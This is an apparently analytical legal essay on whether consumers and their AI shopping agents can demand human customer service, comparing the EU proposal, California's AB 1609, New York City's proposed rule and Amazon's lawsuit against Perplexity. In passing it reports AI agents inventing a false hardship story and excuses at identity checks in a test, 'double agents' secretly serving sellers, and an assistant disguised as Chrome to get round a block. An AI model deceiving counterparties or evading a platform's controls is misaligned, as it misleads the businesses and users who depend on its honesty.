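Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, has argued for rules designed around AI shopping agents, and the Commission's impact assessment cites his work. In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, he notes that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates these agents. He supports the new rules because they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. According to Dolejš, Busch considers the articles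 on agents the most innovative part of the proposal and thinks the disclosure duty should prevent agents from becoming "double agents" that secretly also serve the seller.

Busch's case is persuasive for shopping. A customer can compare two hotels herself, but she can't see that her agent recommended one of them because the agent's provider gets a commission. It is less clear how far the same rules would help in a dispute.

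Article 26 could apply to the 60-euro voucher that Ana's agent might accept, because a settlement is usually a contract. If Ana had chosen to confirm every contract, her agent would have to ask her before giving up the other 340 euros. She could also set a minimum settlement, such as 350 euros, much as a shopper sets a maximum price.

The agent's provider might object that Article 26 is about purchases, not settlements. The information an agent must show its user makes more sense for a new booking than for a compromise over an old one. Parliament and the Council could resolve the question by mentioning settlements explicitly.

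The recitals also state that consumers do not waive their rights by using an agent, even one that acts alone. Ana therefore wouldn't lose her claim just because software booked the room. The hotel site could still argue that she gave up the claim later, when her agent took the voucher.

Article 26 governs how an agent treats its own user. It puts duties on companies such as OpenAI and Meta but doesn't require the hotel site to connect Ana's agent with an employee.

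Another provision, Article 27, could make disputes harder to resolve because it relaxes the duty to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated. This is sensible, since an agent doesn't need a designed web page to read a price. But if Ana's agent had booked the room through the site's own system, there might be no page with the words "free cancellation" for a human reviewer to open. The reviewer would need a record of what the two systems had exchanged.

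Article 26 does not cover financial services. If Ana's agent settled her dispute with the lender, she couldn't rely on the new confirmation rules, even though a loan can harm her far more than a hotel booking can. Financial services customers, who have the most detailed rights to human intervention, would lack the proposed controls over their own agents.

### Objections to the proposal

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, opposes parts of the package. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, contrasts the overlap with the Commission's recent promise to cut red tape. The criticism is partly right about human contact, since banks already have to provide a person in many cases and booking platforms can't rely entirely on bots. But a shop or hotel chain that sells only its own products has no equally clear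 duty, and a single rule might be easier for companies to follow than the current mix.

Cost is a more serious problem for smaller businesses. Dolejš reports that the Act would apply to companies of every size that target EU consumers, with size affecting only the penalties. A family-run hotel can easily let a guest speak with a person, but this is harder for an online business with five employees and 100,000 customers, particularly if consumer agents learn to ask for staff in every dispute. Spain's law leaves out many such businesses.

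Digital rights advocates have the opposite concern. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, argues that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and profit from. Her main example is addictive features such as autoplay, which companies could leave on as long as they let users turn them off. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on such features wanted them off by default. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, whose constant requests for consent frustrated people and gave companies an argument for weakening privacy law.

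She leaves the rules on AI agents for separate analysis, but her criticism applies to them too. Someone who uses an agent to save time may turn off all confirmations on the first day and forget about it.

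## The California act and New York City's proposed rule

Californians will get a general right to human customer service on 1 January 2027, while Europeans may have to wait until 2029. California's governor signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act, or AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. Three weeks later, New York City proposed a rule that covers more kinds of business and also deals with bots that give useless answers. Neither measure requires a company to let a person overrule its bot.

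### What California requires

The Act applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide, whether or not they use chatbots. Its full text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site. Suppose Ana lives in Los Angeles and the hotel site takes in $2 billion a year. If she types "representative" into the site's chat during business hours, the site must make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

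- connect her with a person within 15 minutes
- give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will contact her

Once she is connected, the site must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and all her waits together under an hour. It must offer a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service, though an ordinary menu option or spoken request is enough. It must clearly post any customer service phone number on its website, and it may not pass off its bot as a human.

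The 15-minute deadline does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. The Act exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, phone and water services that already comply with state utility rules, and lines reserved for business-to-business communication.

The Act also covers only paid services. It excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" with a chance to pay later. A streaming company with a free tier could argue that this wording excludes its whole service, including the part subscribers pay for. A prosecutor would reply that it excludes only the free part, which makes more sense in a law about paying customers.

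### From five minutes to a good faith effort

The bill started out much stricter. In *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, a press release from January 2026, the author's office announced that companies would have to provide a live representative within five minutes of a request by chat or phone. The deadlines then changed as follows:

| Version | Time to reach a person | Longest single hold | Total hold time | Standard |
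| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Firm deadline |
| 14 April | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Good faith effort |
| 25 June | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Good faith effort, which commercially reasonable standards satisfy |
| Signed Act | As in June | 15 minutes | 1 hour | As in June, with outages and emergencies named as excuses |

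The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an April version of the bill that required companies to estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, email and phone. The signed Act has neither requirement. Lawmakers also removed the attorney general's power to write detailed regulations.

Companies requested many of these changes. California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter of 15 June on behalf of a large business coalition, discusses the coalition's requested amendments, including the test of "commercially reasonable and practicable standards". Lawmakers accepted that test but added that the standards must be "designed and intended to achieve compliance". The coalition wanted those words removed because a court would have to examine a company's intentions, but lawmakers kept them.

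That phrase could decide whether the 15-minute limit has any effect. Suppose the big hotel sites all keep callers waiting for 40 minutes. One of them could argue that matching its competitors is commercially reasonable. A prosecutor could answer that a company that plans for 40-minute waits hasn't designed its service to meet a 15-minute deadline. The prosecutor's argument seems better, but it would be much harder to make without the added words.

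Lawmakers also rejected several of the coalition's requests. The coalition wanted fines of $2,500 and $5,000, with a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the first fine, and 48 hours for callbacks and appointments. It also wanted the duty to apply only after a bot had failed to address the customer's concerns, but under the signed Act, Ana doesn't have to try the bot before she asks for a person.

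### The union's case

The Communications Workers of America, which represents people who answer customers' calls, sponsored the bill through its District 9. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the union argued that bots leave people in repetitive loops, and that failing to reach help can put their health, jobs and basic needs at risk. It also feared that bots would displace its members. The committee took the concern about displacement seriously, since many customer service jobs pay well and don't require a college degree.

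A union with jobs at stake can still be right about bad service. But a law written to keep staff answering calls doesn't necessarily give them authority to pay refunds. That authority would help customers more, and it might reduce the number of staff a company needed, because fewer people would call back. A vice president of the union's district said in the January press release that members take pride in resolving issues. The April, June and final versions did not require companies to give members the power to resolve them.

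The Senate Judiciary Committee was even less neutral about bots. It opened its analysis by saying that generative AI chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them." The surveys it cites show frustration and a preference for people, but not universal hatred.

### What deadlines cost

The business coalition, which included banks, insurers, travel companies and technology firms, objected most strongly to the deadlines. It argued that companies would have to staff for peak demand at all times, that hurried employees would make mistakes and compromise security, and that companies needed freedom to take urgent cases first. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a libertarian think tank's public comment on the March version, similarly argued that bots help companies handle swings in demand and that a five-minute deadline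 would force them to hire more people instead.

Suppose an airline has 100 representatives who each handle six requests an hour, and a storm brings 1,800 requests in one hour instead of the usual 600. To reach everyone within five minutes, the airline would need close to 300 representatives. Under the signed Act, it could help 600 customers in that hour and give the other 1,200 customers appointments for the next day, which the same staff could handle in two hours. It could also help customers with the most urgent requests first.

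The appointment option therefore meets most of the objection about peaks and urgent cases, but it does so by making customers wait, and a call tomorrow afternoon is little help to a traveller stranded tonight.

The concern about hurried staff is harder to dismiss, because the Act limits waiting, not the length of conversations, and a manager with a full queue may still push employees to finish quickly. The cost is hard to judge because the coalition warns of significant expense in its letter but gives no estimate. The software for handing customers over to a human is becoming easier to buy. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handoff into their AI products, PYMNTS reports, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

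InternetWorks, a trade group quoted in the Senate analysis, warned that companies would drop useful bots because offering one to even a few users could require them to provide human support for everyone. This criticism fits the April version of the bill, which covered only large businesses that offered a chatbot, better than the signed Act. Under the signed Act, a large business that drops its bot still has the same duties. But it might steer customers towards email and web forms, which have no 15-minute deadline.

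### Enforcement without customers

Ana can't sue the hotel site under the Act. Only a public prosecutor can enforce it, and the penalty doesn't go to her. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one.

The maximum penalty depends on how violations are counted. If the site unlawfully kept 1,000 callers from reaching a person and each call counted as a violation, the maximum would be $9,995,000. If its badly designed phone system counted as a single violation, the maximum would be $5,000, or one four-hundred-thousandth of its annual revenue. The business coalition asked lawmakers to rule out penalties per customer or per call, but lawmakers didn't, so prosecutors can at least argue for the larger figure.

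Prosecutors would also need evidence. Reason Foundation objected that companies didn't have to log or report their response times, so the attorney general would have to prove repeated failures from consumer complaints alone. The signed Act still doesn't require a log. A prosecutor could demand call records in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. Consumer agents might help, since they can save the exact time of every request and reply. Such records from several hundred customers would be far more convincing than their memories of a long wait.

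Reason Foundation proposed judging companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, with or without a human. This standard is closer to what Ana wants than a deadline is. But the hotel site would count refusing her as a resolution, so an outsider would need to check some of the closed cases.

Customers may also be able to sue under California's unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that break other laws. Courts have sometimes allowed this even where the other law gave individuals no right to sue, and AB 1609 leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. But Ana would have to show that she lost her money because she couldn't reach a person, and the site's operator would say she lost it because her rate was non-refundable.

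### A representative who can't pay

Under the law, the person Ana reaches is a "customer service agent", which means any natural person, including a contractor, who provides direct customer service or support for the company. The definition does not address what that person can decide.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised this problem with lawmakers in its June letter, asking them to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute deadline, or only one capable of resolving the issue. The signed Act doesn't settle the question directly, but its definition favours the first reading, which would give Ana contact with a human but not necessarily one who could resolve the issue.

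A prosecutor might argue that a company isn't acting in good faith if it knows that nobody its customers can reach is able to reverse a refusal. The one-hour limit on waiting gives this argument some support because it covers "escalation queues", so lawmakers evidently expected some customers to reach more senior staff. But the limit doesn't require the site to employ a supervisor who can refund Ana.

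Companies have reasons not to give every representative that power. An employee who can pay any refund on request is an obvious target for fraud, and the coalition was already worried that time pressure would make staff careless. A company could instead let only a small team reopen disputed cases. The Act's appointment option would give it a day to find the right person, but wouldn't require it to use the time that way.

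### When the agent types the request

The Act defines a "customer" as a natural person who lives in California, according to the address on her account, so Ana qualifies but her agent doesn't. If the agent types "representative" while she is at work, the hotel site's operator could claim that no customer has asked for a human representative.

Ana would say she made the request herself through software, much as she might dictate a message to her phone. The Act accepts any commonly understood command and doesn't require the customer to type it personally. Her reading seems more natural, at least if the site accepts that the agent may act for her. Her argument would be weaker if she had never wanted to talk to anyone and her agent asked for a person in every chat by default.

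Even if the request counts, it isn't clear who has to be connected to the representative. If a representative joins the chat after 12 minutes and finds the agent there, the site has presumably met its deadline. If the site offers an appointment instead, the agent must pass it on to Ana or take the call itself. A representative who insists on speaking to Ana might close the case when she doesn't pick up, and the site could say that it had complied with the law.

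The choice of channel could matter more than who typed the request. A customer whose agent sends emails loses the 15-minute deadline. A customer whose agent uses a channel built for software on both ends may lose the right to reach a person at all, because "exclusive business lines" are exempt. These lines are not meant for general customer use and are reserved for employees or business-to-business communication. The coalition wanted the exemption for ordinary corporate and government clients, which is reasonable. But if OpenAI's or Meta's servers sent refund claims directly to the hotel site, the company running the site could describe the connection as business-to-business communication.

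A prosecutor could reply that Ana's refund is a consumer matter regardless of whose server delivers the claim. The site would have another argument if it opened the channel after the Act took effect, because the Act doesn't require a business to offer customer service through a platform that it hadn't made available to customers by 1 January 2027. Lawmakers probably meant to spare companies from having to add a phone line or a chat window. The site could still cite the clause, even though the Act also requires a route to a person on every platform where a company provides customer service. Until a court decides, Ana's agent would do better to use the ordinary chat.

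AB 1609 also doesn't require Ana's agent to tell the representative that it is software, though the site may have to disclose that its bot is a bot. California's 2018 bot law doesn't obviously require the agent to disclose this either, because in commerce it covers deception meant to encourage a purchase or sale, and a refund claim is neither.

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its rule on 20 October 2026. The city called it the first of its kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). California's Act was already three weeks old, so that description fits only some parts of the proposal, notably its treatment of useless answers.

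The rule would cover any customer service system in which technology rather than a person does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. A business would not need $500 million in revenue to be covered. The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the definition doesn't depend on whether a system uses AI, so it covers old phone menus as well as new chatbots. This avoids arguments about what counts as AI, which makes little difference to a caller stuck in a menu.

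A business would have to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human. Failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice, according to *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie. If a business has promised customer service, the rule would also treat it as deceptive and unconscionable to repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or to give them unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information.

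New York City's proposed rule guarantees access to a human less firmly than news reports suggest. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a duty to connect people to a human quickly if the chatbot can't fulfil their requests. *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026) mentions a requirement to offer a simple way to reach one. Brinsa's more detailed account describes a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning that the city presumes a business is breaking the rule if it offers no way to reach a person, unless the business shows otherwise. The business might try to do so by showing that its bot solves customers' problems without staff.

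Customers would normally take a single step, such as pressing 0, to join a queue and get an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could choose one of seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form or a callback with a stated timeframe. On a busy afternoon, the hotel site could therefore give Ana an email address, whereas in California it would at least have to try to offer her an appointment by the next business day.

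Even this would help some people. Brinsa describes an anonymous commenter who had to yell at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message about a prescription, and who would have been content with voicemail.

### How the city would enforce it

The proposal rests on the city's Consumer Protection Law, which bans deceptive or unconscionable trade practices. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale to corporate clients, explains that the department can't currently challenge a practice as unconscionable until it completes a long rulemaking process. Without the rule, the department could challenge a chatbot loop only as deceptive. A bill introduced on 12 November, the Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention Act, would let the department act faster against practices that take unfair advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge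 or ability. Levine and the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, support the bill.

The fines are small: $525 for the first violation, $1,050 for the second and $3,500 for each one after that. But the department can also ask a court to order restitution, which means returning money to customers. AB 1609 provides only for penalties, so Ana could conceivably get her money back through a successful case in New York but not through one in California.

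The ban on erroneous information might be the most useful part of the proposal for Ana. Suppose she lives in Brooklyn, and the site's bot keeps telling her that her booking is non-refundable. If the booking page promised free cancellation and that promise was binding, the bot has repeatedly given her false information. The city would then have to look into whether the page or the database was right, which the bot never checked. The company would answer that its bot gave a relevant, prompt and accurate account of its records. Someone at the department would have to decide between them, which is unlikely to happen for one booking but might if several thousand customers had the same complaint.

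The rule is harder to apply when Ana's agent deals with the site for her. A notice that the site uses a bot helps her only if her agent passes it on. The site could also argue that sending software through the same menu 50 times isn't unreasonable, because it wastes no person's time. That argument addresses only the harm of lost time. Ana still doesn't have her money, and Levine also accused companies of hiding behind technology to "stymie refunds".

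Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) reports that the department cited new research by the advocacy group itself and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. On 17 November, WilmerHale still listed the rule as proposed. Levine said that the start date would depend on how many comments the department received, and that companies would then get a transition period. He hopes that other cities and states will copy the rule.

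### Food delivery and a federal bill

California already has a narrower law that might suit Ana better than either of these. AB 578, signed in 2025, requires food delivery platforms to give a full refund when an order never arrives or the wrong one is delivered, and to let customers reach a person when the automated system can't resolve a problem. The law sets what the customer is owed, so the person who answers doesn't need special authority to make an exception.

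A similar rule for hotels could make the terms shown on the booking page override the site's internal record. The bot could apply that rule itself, and Ana would need a person only if the site disputed her screenshot. But lawmakers would have to write a rule for each common kind of dispute, and hotel bookings go wrong in more ways than takeaway orders do.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two US senators introduced in 2025, is mostly about protecting American jobs. According to a news report quoted in the Senate analysis, it would require human agents to disclose their location, AI agents to disclose that they are AI, and both to transfer customers to a call centre in the United States on request. The bill would extend access to a human well beyond California, but would not guarantee human review. By June 2026, federal efforts of this kind had not succeeded.

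## Whether an AI agent can demand a human on its user's behalf

Lawmakers wrote most rights to reach a human for people who would ask for one themselves. California's new Act, for instance, defines a customer as a natural person. If Ana's agent asks a hotel's site for a person, the hotel could object that its terms ban software from the site, that Ana hasn't asked for anything herself, or that it can't rely on what the agent says in her name. A company could lose on one of these objections and still win on another.

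### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In the leading court case on whether agents may use a company's website, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things for her.

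Amazon and Perplexity had argued about this for a year. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, which risked making returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's assistant in its store, disguised as the Google Chrome browser, and blocked it. Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours.

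Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and to respect its decisions about what they could do. It argued that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and that attackers could trick it into giving away customers' data. The concern about price and delivery has little to do with refunds, since a customer who disputes a charge has already bought the product. The security concern applies fully, because an agent that claims a refund may be logged in to the same account.

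In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity over its Comet browser. District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). She had some precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held there that a platform could shut out a third party even if users had shared their passwords with it (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

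The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it within days, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and threw it out on 4 August. The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
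3. The servers send back instructions, and the assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The ruling covers only the two hacking laws and Comet's design. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises agent providers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other companies' websites. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent whose browser runs in its provider's data centre.

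The court also left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service, in a footnote quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). This may move the legal risk onto customers. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's rules on agents apply to users who deploy them. A customer who sends an agent to claim a refund could therefore be the one breaking the contract.

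On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's attempt to overturn the decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). With the case back before the district court, Amazon turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misinforming the appeals court about whether its servers contact Amazon's. If Amazon can show that they do, it might be able to revive the hacking claims.

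Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Other companies see agents as a source of sales. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, let Muse in.

### What a ban on agents would mean for Ana

The ruling has no force in the EU, but the hotel site could try the same approach there by banning agents in its terms and blocking them with software. The Amazon case does not give an agent a right to enter a company's chat.

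If the site bans her agent, Ana can still ask for a person some other way. Her agent could write the request, and she could send it from her own email account in a few seconds. A term that barred customers from using software for any complaint would be harder to defend, because EU law can treat a term as unfair if it hinders consumers from using their legal remedies. The site's operator would answer that Ana can still complain herself.

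Bans also discourage agents from identifying themselves. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon has a fair point that a company should know when it is dealing with software. But if the hotel site turns away every agent that identifies itself, Ana is better off using one that doesn't. Requiring agents to identify themselves would work only if companies also had to accept disputes from those that did.

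### California's authorized agents

Even if the site lets the agent in, its operator may still say that the request for a human came from software and not from Ana. California's privacy law has dealt with a similar problem since 2020.

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, residents can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, have the data corrected or deleted, or tell the company to stop selling it. They can appoint an *authorized agent*, a person or business that sends these requests for them. Consumer Reports has acted as one through an app called Permission Slip. How much proof a company may demand depends on the request:

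| How the request arrives | Signed permission from the customer | Direct check with the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent asks to see, correct or delete data | Company may require it | Company may ask her to verify her identity or confirm the permission |
| Agent asks the company to stop selling data | Company may require it | Not allowed |
| Agent holds a power of attorney | Not needed | Not allowed |
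| Browser sends an opt-out signal | Not needed | Not allowed |

The rules are stricter where an impostor could do more damage. Requests for a copy of someone's data face stricter rules than requests to stop selling it, because an impostor could use the former to steal the data but would do the person little harm by stopping its sale.

California enforces these limits. In March 2025, its privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because the carmaker had made customers confirm directly that they had authorised an agent, even for requests to stop selling their data. This extra step made customers do work they had delegated to the agent.

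The browser signal is the closest existing parallel to a request from an AI agent. A user turns on a setting once, and her browser sends each website she visits a signal not to sell her data. Companies covered by the rule must treat the signal as her request, although no person sends it at the time.

An AI agent can't be an authorized agent, because the definition covers only people and businesses. A company such as OpenAI or Meta could be one, but it would have to protect the customer's information and use it only to carry out the request, verify identity or prevent fraud. Those would be sensible conditions for any company that wanted its AI agents to demand a human on users' behalf.

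### Carrying the rule over to a request for a human

A request for a human is more like an opt-out than a request for data. Connecting someone with an employee reveals no private information and moves no money, so a signed permission should be enough at that stage. The hotel site would need a stronger check before discussing the details of Ana's booking or sending money to a new account. An impostor would have little to gain from a refund to the card she had paid with.

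For Ana, the permission could be a short record with her name, the booking number, the name of the agent's provider and an expiry date. It would allow the agent to ask for human review and receive the decision, but not to settle for less than 350 euros. If the site's operator doubted the record, it could send one email to the address on the booking to ask whether she had authorised the request. She could answer on her phone during a break.

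The comparison is imperfect because a company can process an opt-out automatically, while every request for a human takes up an employee's time. The site therefore has a better reason than Honda had to ask whether Ana wants what her agent has requested. It seems fair for the site to ask her to confirm once per dispute, but not for every message.

California's customer service law, unlike its privacy law, doesn't mention agents. A customer whose agent typed the request for a human could cite the Ninth Circuit's reasoning by analogy, since it would be odd if a person could use a tool to enter a website but not to ask for help there.

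In the EU, Ana could request human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bot's refusal counted as a significant automated decision. European data protection regulators already accept that someone else can request a person's data on her behalf, and that the company may check the authorisation. Nothing obvious prevents the same approach for human intervention, though Article 22 doesn't mention representatives.

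### What a company owes when its bot is wrong

The best-known ruling on what a company's bot tells customers came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After the death of Jake Moffatt's grandmother in 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, but Air Canada refused the reduction and later offered a $200 coupon.

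Moffatt turned down the coupon and took the case to the tribunal with a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

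The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a bot that promised too much, while the hotel site's bot refuses to pay. But the tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was accurate and another wasn't. Ana could make the same argument about a booking page and a database she has never seen.

Using an agent might weaken that argument. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to trust the chatbot without checking the linked page. Ana's agent could have read every page of the hotel site in seconds before booking, so the hotel might argue that relying on only one was careless. A court that accepted this would give customers with agents less protection than customers without them, which would be strange if the agent never showed Ana the other pages.

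Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same view as the tribunal in its guidance of 9 March 2026 for businesses whose AI agents answer queries, process refunds or recommend products. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a business is responsible for what its agent does even if another company designed or supplied it. Under the guidance, the hotel site couldn't blame its software supplier if the bot ignored a customer's right to cancel.

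The CMA also wants businesses to have an experienced person monitor the agent's results and complaints about it, and to fix problems quickly. An employee who checks a sample of chats might discover that the site has recorded hundreds of flexible bookings as non-refundable. Ana would benefit if the site then corrected old cases as well as new ones, but monitoring alone, unlike human review, doesn't entitle her to a fresh decision.

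### What a customer owes when her agent is wrong

If the hotel site must honor what its bot agrees to, it can argue that Ana must do the same for hers. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every US state has adopted, already provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed the terms. An American customer whose agent accepted a 60-euro voucher couldn't escape the settlement just by saying she had never seen it.

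Treating the two sides equally may not be fair, because they have different amounts of control. The hotel site chooses its bot, decides what the bot may pay, and can test it on thousands of past cases. Ana can only set a few limits and hope that her agent respects them. The agent's provider can do more than either Ana or the site to prevent mistakes such as the false story about a mother's illness in the Vals AI test. If the site paid a refund because of such a story, it would have good reason to ask for the money back, but not to call Ana a fraudster if she knew nothing about the story.

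Existing EU rules don't settle how the customer, the agent's provider and the seller should share these losses, according to CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, which Busch wrote for the Brussels think tank in July 2026. The paper warns that consumers will have little reason to trust agents without clear rules on liability. It sets out three priorities for lawmakers:

- Clarify when contracts made through agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them.
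- Have companies build information duties, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents use.
- Adjust the rules to the type of agent, since one that asks its user to confirm every step carries different risks from one that acts alone.

The Digital Fairness Act has since taken up part of the third idea by letting users choose how much freedom their agents have. The second idea could help Ana most. Consumer Reports' draft format for messages between agents and companies had no signal for requesting a person, but a protocol with built-in redress could add one and attach her signed permission, so the site couldn't claim not to know who was asking.

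CERRE also concludes that lawmakers now run a greater risk by acting too late than by acting before the technology settles. That seems right for authority and liability, because companies are already setting their own rules on both in their terms of service.

### Whether Ana has to appear herself

Even a company that accepts agents may insist that the customer join the call or chat before an employee reviews her case. It can give three respectable reasons:

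- **Identity.** The employee will discuss an account that contains personal and payment details. In the Vals AI test, agents failed identity checks and one of them invented excuses.
- **Fraud.** A criminal with a stolen password could have an agent claim refunds while the real customer knew nothing about it.
- **Load.** A customer who must spend ten minutes on a claim will drop the ones she doesn't care about, which leaves staff more time for the rest.

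The argument against is that Ana hired an agent to avoid doing this herself. If the site offers her a call at 11 on a Tuesday morning, she must leave work or lose the review. The site chooses the time and saves 400 euros if she misses the call, so it has little reason to make the time convenient.

A phone call is also becoming weak proof of identity. Muse can already phone businesses, and contractors reportedly placed some of its early calls, so a human voice doesn't show that the customer is calling. The site would still need another check, such as a code sent to her phone, and it could run that check without a conversation.

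Tomás, an invented customer, has had a stroke and can no longer manage a phone call. He can read short messages and choose between answers, and his agent writes the rest. A rule requiring him to speak to the reviewer would end his claim, however strong it was.

American disability law offers a partial precedent. Deaf people and people with speech disabilities can make calls through a relay service, in which an operator passes messages back and forth. Businesses must answer these calls as they answer any others, so a company can't reject a customer just because someone else conveys her words. But the relay caller stays on the line, so the rule doesn't establish that a company must deal with an intermediary when the customer is absent.

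Tomás could confirm his claim by answering a single written question. It would be simpler for the site to offer this option to everyone, because if it were only for disabled customers, he would have to reveal his disability, and perhaps prove it, to get a refund. A relative with a power of attorney could confirm claims for customers who can't do so themselves, as in California's privacy rules.

An agent can also hide its user's need for help. Malloch and Rust note that agents could let consumers anonymize themselves, which would complicate legal tests of whether a customer is vulnerable. A reviewer who reads the agent's fluent letters may not realize that Tomás needs a decision written in short, plain sentences. He should be able to have his agent disclose this need, but not be required to.

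Viktor, another invented user, has his agent file 1,000 refund claims with the hotel site. If each review takes 15 minutes, one employee will need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to review them all. Whether the site should require anyone to appear depends on whose claims they are.

The site can check Viktor's claims without a conversation. If he has made up the customers, most of his claims fail as soon as the site looks for a matching booking. If he has broken into real accounts, a message to the customer's phone and a refund to the original card would stop most of the fraud.

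Viktor might instead represent 1,000 real guests who have each given permission. Making every guest attend a ten-minute call would take about 167 hours of their time. Some would drop out because they were busy, ill or hated phone calls, though their claims would be no weaker than the others. If all the guests relied on the same booking page, a reviewer could decide once what the page promised and apply the answer to everyone.

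The case is hardest for the site when all 1,000 bookings are Viktor's own. He can prove his identity as often as the site asks, but that doesn't show whether he deserves the money. If the problem is the number of claims, the site needs a rule about numbers, such as a fee or a limit, instead of an identity check.

The site would still have good reason to question Ana herself when she knows something it can't learn from her agent or the records. A reviewer might need to know whether she saw the words "free cancellation" before or after she paid. She could answer that in writing after work.

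## Platform appeals in Europe and whether human reviewers change outcomes

Suppose the hotel site deals with Ana's agent and has an employee open her file. If the employee just confirms the bot's refusal, a human has reviewed Ana's case, but she is no more likely to be paid.

Social media and online marketplaces provide the largest test of whether a right to human involvement changes outcomes. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove their posts or suspend their accounts. Article 20(6) bars platforms from deciding these complaints solely by automated means.

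The Act doesn't give Ana the same right over a refund. But if she posts a review on a booking platform saying the platform kept her 400 euros, and a filter removes the review, Article 20 applies. Her right to human involvement would be clearer for the review than for the refund.

### From a deleted review to an outside body

Ana's challenge to the removal could go through these stages:

1. The platform tells her why it removed the review and whether it used automated means.
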